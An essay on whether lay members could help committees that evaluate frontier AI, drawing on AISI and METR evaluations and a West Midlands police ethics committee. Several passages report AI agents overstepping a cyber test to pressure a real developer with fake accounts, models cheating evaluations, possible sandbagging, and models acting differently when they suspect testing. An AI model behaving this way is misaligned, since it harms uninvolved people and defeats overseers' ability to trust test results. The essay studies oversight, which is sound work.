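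Tests can also harm people who are not involved in them. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes what is apparently the same incident, in which the model used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and resumed most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

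The developer was in effect a research subject who had never agreed to take part. Members of research ethics committees are used to asking who a study could hurt, whether those people know about it and who can stop it. They can ask these questions without understanding the code. A lay member would probably have more influence over how a test deals with these questions than over its technical content, provided evaluators bring their plans to the committee before running the test.

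### What a result means

Lay members will probably have less influence on these bodies than on other technical committees, because the evidence is specialised and the obvious reading of a result can be wrong. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model may seem to have solved a difficult problem when it has only found a loophole in the test.

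A model might also hide an ability. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident in the results, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR's experts therefore had to trust the company on some points, and a lay member would have to trust both the experts and the company.

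A further problem is that some models suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

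Anthropic's own audit used a stricter measure than whether the model considered that it might be in a test. It found that this awareness shaped a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

Suppose evaluators run 500 tests and the model shows suspicion in all but 20 (4%). Even if it behaves well in all 20, it could still misbehave up to 14% of the time when it suspects nothing, at the usual 95% confidence level. The other 480 tests can't narrow that range if suspicion changes how the model behaves.

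A lay member could ask how a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, and members of the Cambridge board asked a similar question about laboratories. But a lay member would find it much harder to judge the answer. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Their training may have improved, or they may have noticed the test. A lay member might make sure the committee discusses both explanations, but would have little basis for choosing between them.

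More of METR's evidence now depends on human judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A score based on this kind of judgement is partly an opinion, but the opinion is about a technical product, so lay members can contribute little more to it than to an automatic score.

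### Who accepts the risk

Lay members have the strongest claim to be heard on how much danger the public should accept, but a seat at AISI would not give them a vote on that question. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* explains that the institute's trends report is not intended to make policy recommendations. Companies decide when to release their models, within any limits governments set.

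Measuring a risk and judging it overlap in practice. The government announced that the time AISI's staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, and called this a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable. Several hours may be enough to discourage a bored teenager, but not a criminal gang. Describing the change as great progress therefore involves a judgement about which attackers matter, and a lay member could challenge that description.

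If a body evaluating frontier AI voted on acceptable risk, US drug committees would be the closest precedent. Consumer and patient representatives on those committees vote only slightly differently from the scientists. One or two lay votes on an AI committee would probably also make a modest difference and seldom decide the result.

### Secrecy and the missing consent form

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

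A lay member with access to the full evidence could check whether the public version represents it fairly. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a reader who sees only the conclusion could easily miss how uncertain it is. This is similar to checking a consent form, the task on which lay members most often make a difference. However, a lay member would struggle to judge whether a paragraph would help a competitor, so they would probably influence the wording more than the redactions.

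Evaluators have no close equivalent of the consent form, which every member can read and the committee can send back, but they could create one. Before each model release, they could write a two-page public statement of what they tested, what they did not test and what they still don't know. Lay members could refuse to approve the statement until they understood it.

Secrecy would also isolate lay members. A patient on a NICE committee can ask a charity what other patients think, and the Cambridge board could call another witness. A lay member who has signed a confidentiality agreement can consult only the people in the room, most of whom are experts. Security checks might shrink the pool of candidates and favour former officials, who are already used to secrecy and to the people who work under it.

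### Learning at the speed of the models

At METR's current rate, time horizons would grow about 1.8-fold between meetings of a committee that meets every three months. They would grow almost sixfold in the nine months that one carer at NICE needed to understand how her committee worked. A lay member's technical training would soon be out of date, but questions about who might get hurt would still be relevant.

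Some evaluators want outside testing to start while a company is still training a model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Axios that external deployment is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". AISI also thinks risks are emerging earlier, during development. Earlier testing would give lay members more time to read and ask questions. But they would also see more of a company's secrets, so the company would have more reason to keep them out.

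### A committee that reviews police AI

At least one committee with lay members already reviews AI. In 2019, a committee began advising West Midlands Police, in England, on the ethics of projects from the force's internal data science lab. *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (West Midlands PCC, 2019) states that the committee gives independent advice to the chief constable and to the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force. The committee cannot stop a project.

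The West Midlands ethics committee includes academics in law, computer science and ethics, people from policing, and some lay members. Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible* describes it only as a body of independent experts. The West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2023) records a three-hour online meeting that May, attended by the chair, ten other committee members, police and the commissioner's staff.

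*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten committee members, six police and lab staff, and ten representatives of community groups. Marion Oswald, who led the study, had chaired the committee since it began, and the 2023 minutes list Claire Paterson-Young as a member. In an earlier paper based on the committee's minutes, *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (2022), Oswald concedes that critics could find her too close to the process and overly supportive of it.

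The committee clearly changed some projects. One, called Most Serious Violence, was meant to predict who would commit a gun or knife offence within two years. Developers reported a figure of 54%, and the committee repeatedly answered that this wasn't good enough. The project later turned out to contain a coding error, and the true figure was much lower. Members did not have to find the error to see that 54% was a weak reason for police to visit someone's home. The developers shelved the project, partly because of the committee's objections.

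In another case, the committee's concerns led the lab to change a model that predicts which offenders will commit very harmful crimes. The lab removed records of stop-and-searches in which officers had found nothing. The committee's interventions in these cases were probably decisive, but Oswald and colleagues do not separate lay members' contributions from specialists', so it is unclear whether lay members were responsible.

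The same model also shows what a committee can miss. In 2021–22 its accuracy was 92%, but its precision was only 38%, meaning that 62 of every 100 people it flagged as likely to commit very harmful crimes were false alarms. Precision had fallen since the first tests, yet the minutes record no comment on this from the committee. The minutes are not a full transcript, and the lab's rebuilt version was already doing better. Still, a lay member might have had a strong opinion about the false alarms if someone had explained the figure in those terms.

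Members without technical training came to rely on those who had it. One recalled that in 2019 and 2020 the lab's attempts to explain its data science "didn't ultimately work very well". The committee then recruited statisticians and data scientists, and this member concluded, "I don't need to understand some of the technical stuff anymore." This division of labour is sensible as long as the specialists notice the right things.

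Some police staff wanted to narrow the committee's task and objected when members discussed whether the police should use drones at all, because the chief constable had already decided that. A committee member replied that limiting discussion could stop people from saying something useful. Scientists narrowed the task of American biosafety committees in a similar way. A developer might likewise tell an AI committee that whether to build a model is outside its remit.

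One police interviewee complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for the committee's permission, which they did not need. An advisory body can evidently cause delay if the people it advises take it seriously. The commissioner's support probably helped the committee to be taken seriously. According to the West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024), the newly re-elected commissioner wanted to make the committee a core function of his office.

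Members knew less about what happened after they gave their advice. Projects had no set date for returning to the committee once they were in use, and one member said of approved projects, "I don't think we really ever go back." The public could not easily find out either. The commissioner's office had published minutes for 19 of the committee's first 20 meetings, though one community representative doubted that the researchers would find anyone who had read them. The minutes did not systematically record whether the lab had followed the advice.

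The *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* gives more recent examples from the committee's successor. After members raised concerns about a chatbot that answers non-emergency calls, the force made it tell callers that they are not talking to a person. Callers can also now bypass it to reach one. The panel asked the lab to do more work on an algorithm that predicts high-harm crime linked to stalking, and then bring it back. It also persuaded the police to take a gentler approach to children who have indecent images of themselves or their partners. Most of these questions do not require technical training. However, the report is the panel's own account of its success, and its claim to have strengthened its independence is hard to reconcile with the commissioner's chief executive joining the panel in the same year.

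Police AI is an easier subject for lay members than frontier AI because the models are simpler, most of the papers are public and the people at risk live nearby. A lay member of a frontier AI body would probably have less influence than one on the West Midlands committee, where even the chair could not show how much lay members had contributed.

### When the experts disagree

Experts on AI safety often disagree, which weakens the case for deferring to them. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026) used 92 pairs of safety research proposals in which experts had labelled the better one. It estimates that people would match these labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

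In the earlier example, a toxicologist who was right nine times in ten was right in six of every seven disagreements with a lay member. An expert who is right only 77% of the time would be right in 69% of them. It still makes sense for the lay member to defer if the only choice is between the two opinions, but there is more to gain from hearing a second expert.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested whether non-experts can judge between experts who disagree. Judges answered hard questions about a text they had not read. Two debaters who had read it argued for different answers and could reveal short quotations. The judges chose correctly 84% of the time. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74% of the time. About half of their mistakes in that setup came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

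*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI models as the debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022) found no benefit when people read one argument for each side and the debaters did not reply to each other. Hearing the experts answer each other, as happened at the Cambridge hearings, may therefore be important.

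The judges in these experiments had an easier task than lay members evaluating frontier AI would have. One debater always defended the correct answer, whereas two experts on a new model may both be wrong. The judges could also rely on quotations from the text, while a company might redact the equivalent evidence. The results support letting lay members question opposing experts, but they do not show that lay members would reach the right answer about a model.

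AI assistants could help lay members with some of the work. An assistant could have pointed out that 38% precision meant 62 of every 100 alarms were false, or rewritten a technical report in plain language. Evaluators already use AI to monitor other AI. Models are less reliable on questions of judgement. The best model in *TASTE* matched the experts' labels only 60% of the time, and in METR's tests models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

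AI assistants might reduce deference that comes from fear, because a lay member who is afraid of looking foolish in front of a scientist can ask an assistant anything. But they could increase deference that comes from trust, because they answer fluently whether or not they are right. The assistant might also be a product of the company under review. The debate experiments suggest giving lay members two assistants, one arguing for release and one against, each linking its claims to evidence. An evaluator could test this by giving half its lay members two opposing assistants and the other half one, planting the same error in the advice both groups receive, and counting how many members of each group notice it.

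### Who wants lay seats

Oswald and colleagues recommend that a police AI committee include "genuine representation from the community". They also want specialists to translate between community members and the lab, and more time for members to understand the technical work. In a letter about the government's plans for AI regulation, Oswald (2023) proposed building review into how public bodies develop and buy AI. These proposals concern AI in public services. Evaluators such as Hobbhahn have asked for earlier access for outside experts, which is a separate matter from adding lay members.

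The people who might fill the seats have doubts too. One community representative in the West Midlands suspected that public bodies ask for volunteers to avoid paying staff. Another described police panels whose members "make nice comfortable kind of noises" while nothing changes. Several worried that they did not know enough about AI. A committee member admitted that approaching particular people to make the committee more diverse would partly be a way to be seen doing the right thing.

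AISI's staff could reasonably object that what a model can do is a matter of fact, so a lay vote on it would make the results less credible. This is a good argument against lay votes on test results, but a weaker one against giving lay members a role in protecting outsiders from tests or in writing the public statement.

### One release decision under two designs

Suppose a future law lets a 12-member body decide whether companies may release new models. Its evaluators report that a model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software, and that they got around its safeguards in six hours. The model behaved well in tests but nearly always suspected it was being tested. The company's engineer credits the good behaviour to better training, while one evaluator thinks the suspicion explains it. The company wants to release the model in ten days, and most of the body's 11 experts lean towards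 approving it.

In the first design, the twelfth member, a retired head teacher, holds the only lay seat. She gets a 150-page report four days before a three-hour meeting, in which an equal share of the speaking time would be 15 minutes. She wonders whether hospitals know about the flaws, but the discussion is about the safeguards, and she assumes that somebody has dealt with the question. Judging by the record of other committees, she will most likely improve the wording of the public summary and vote with the majority. She would do better if the chair asked for her opinion or the doubtful evaluator took her side.

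The second design has the same 11 experts and five lay members, who have worked together for a year and have access to the secret evidence. The lay members judge only whether the people most likely to be harmed if the safeguards fail have had a fair chance to protect themselves. They don't vote on whether the test results are valid. If at least three of the five think those people haven't had a fair chance, they can postpone the release once, for 14 days, but must say what they want done in that time.

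Each of them writes down any concerns before the meeting, and they then question the engineer and the doubtful evaluator together. Two have written down the same question about hospitals. They learn that a fix exists but 40 hospitals haven't installed it. Four of the five vote for a delay, and the hospitals get two weeks to install the fix.

Rough guesses show where the difference comes from. Suppose a lay member has a 30% chance of thinking of the hospitals, a 50% chance of then mentioning them and a 40% chance of getting the others to act. The single member then succeeds 6% of the time (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4). With five members who think independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one thinks of the hospitals, which raises the chance of success to 17%. If the written notes raise the chance of mentioning the problem to 90%, and the power to delay raises the chance of action to 60%, the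 chance of success reaches 45%. If the five think so alike that they are equivalent to only two independent members, it falls to 28%.

The 14-day delay also keeps hospitals from using the model to find other flaws in their systems. If a rival company releases a similar model the same week, the delay achieves little. A panel with the power to delay releases may feel that it should use that power, and companies might then treat the delay as routine and submit models two weeks early.

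The narrow question also leaves out whether the model would behave as well if it did not suspect a test. That could matter more than the hospitals, and researchers might need months to find out. The five lay members cannot delay the release for that reason. The head teacher, who could vote on anything, could have voted no because of it, but she would probably have needed several of the experts to join her.
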